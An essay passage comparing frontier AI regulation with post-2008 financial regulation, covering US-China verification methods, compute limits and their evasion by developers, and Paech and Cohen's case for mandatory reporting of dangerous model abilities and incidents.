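*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides verification methods into oversight by people, technical proof, and checks built into the computing infrastructure. The paper, which has both Chinese and Western authors and appeared five days after the Shenzhen meeting, cautions that the methods are at different stages of development and that the two countries still need to find ones they would both accept. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay by Dong on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case for cryptographic records that would show what a system had done without revealing its weights or data.

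Developers could also get round a limit on computing power, much as banks got round Basel I. A developer with better algorithms or distilled data could build a more dangerous model within the limit, so governments would have to lower it over time. A limit on what models can do would be harder to evade, but MIRI considers frontier models' abilities difficult to measure for now. Bank supervisors also lacked a perfect measure of risk, but they had a century of bank failures to learn from.

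### The case for learning from 2008

Philipp Paech, a law professor at the London School of Economics, thinks governments are repeating the mistakes that financial regulators made before 2008. His OECD working paper with Natalie Cohen, *Regulatory governance of the digital economy* (2026), compares finance with digital markets. They find the same basic problems in both, including companies that know far more than their supervisors and risks that spread between countries. They draw on eighteen case studies, according to LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026).

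In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech argues that governments should require reporting before anything goes wrong, because about $60 trillion of bank-like business lay almost entirely outside regulators' view before the crisis. He also wants rules to depend on what a company does, not on its legal form. Such rules would have covered the conduits, and would also cover a company that adds a token human reviewer to escape the EU's AI Act. He recommends attaching conditions to market access so that countries have some influence over companies based elsewhere.

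Paech accepts that coordination will be harder than it was in finance. After 2008 supervisors could agree on the goal of stability, but governments disagree about privacy, competition and free expression, and technical standards will not settle those disputes. The disputes are a larger obstacle to rules for social media than to narrow rules on frontier AI, because even the US and Chinese governments, which have very different views of free speech, both want to prevent terrorists from being able to make a pathogen.

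The comparison is more seriously misleading about military power. Paech and Cohen focus mainly on regulating companies, and bank regulators never had to worry that strict capital rules would help a foreign army. Governments could also correct financial rules after a crisis. They tightened liquidity rules after 2008 because they had watched banks run out of cash, but waiting for an AI disaster of similar size before tightening AI rules could do far more harm.

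The case for reporting requirements carries over most easily from finance to frontier AI. Such requirements would have shown regulators Long-Term Capital Management's swaps before the fund nearly failed. A duty to report a frontier model's dangerous abilities and serious incidents would take little time from research, and a military rival would gain nothing if the reports stayed secret. The reports would also give governments some of the evidence they need to decide whether a stricter rule is worth the delay it would cause.
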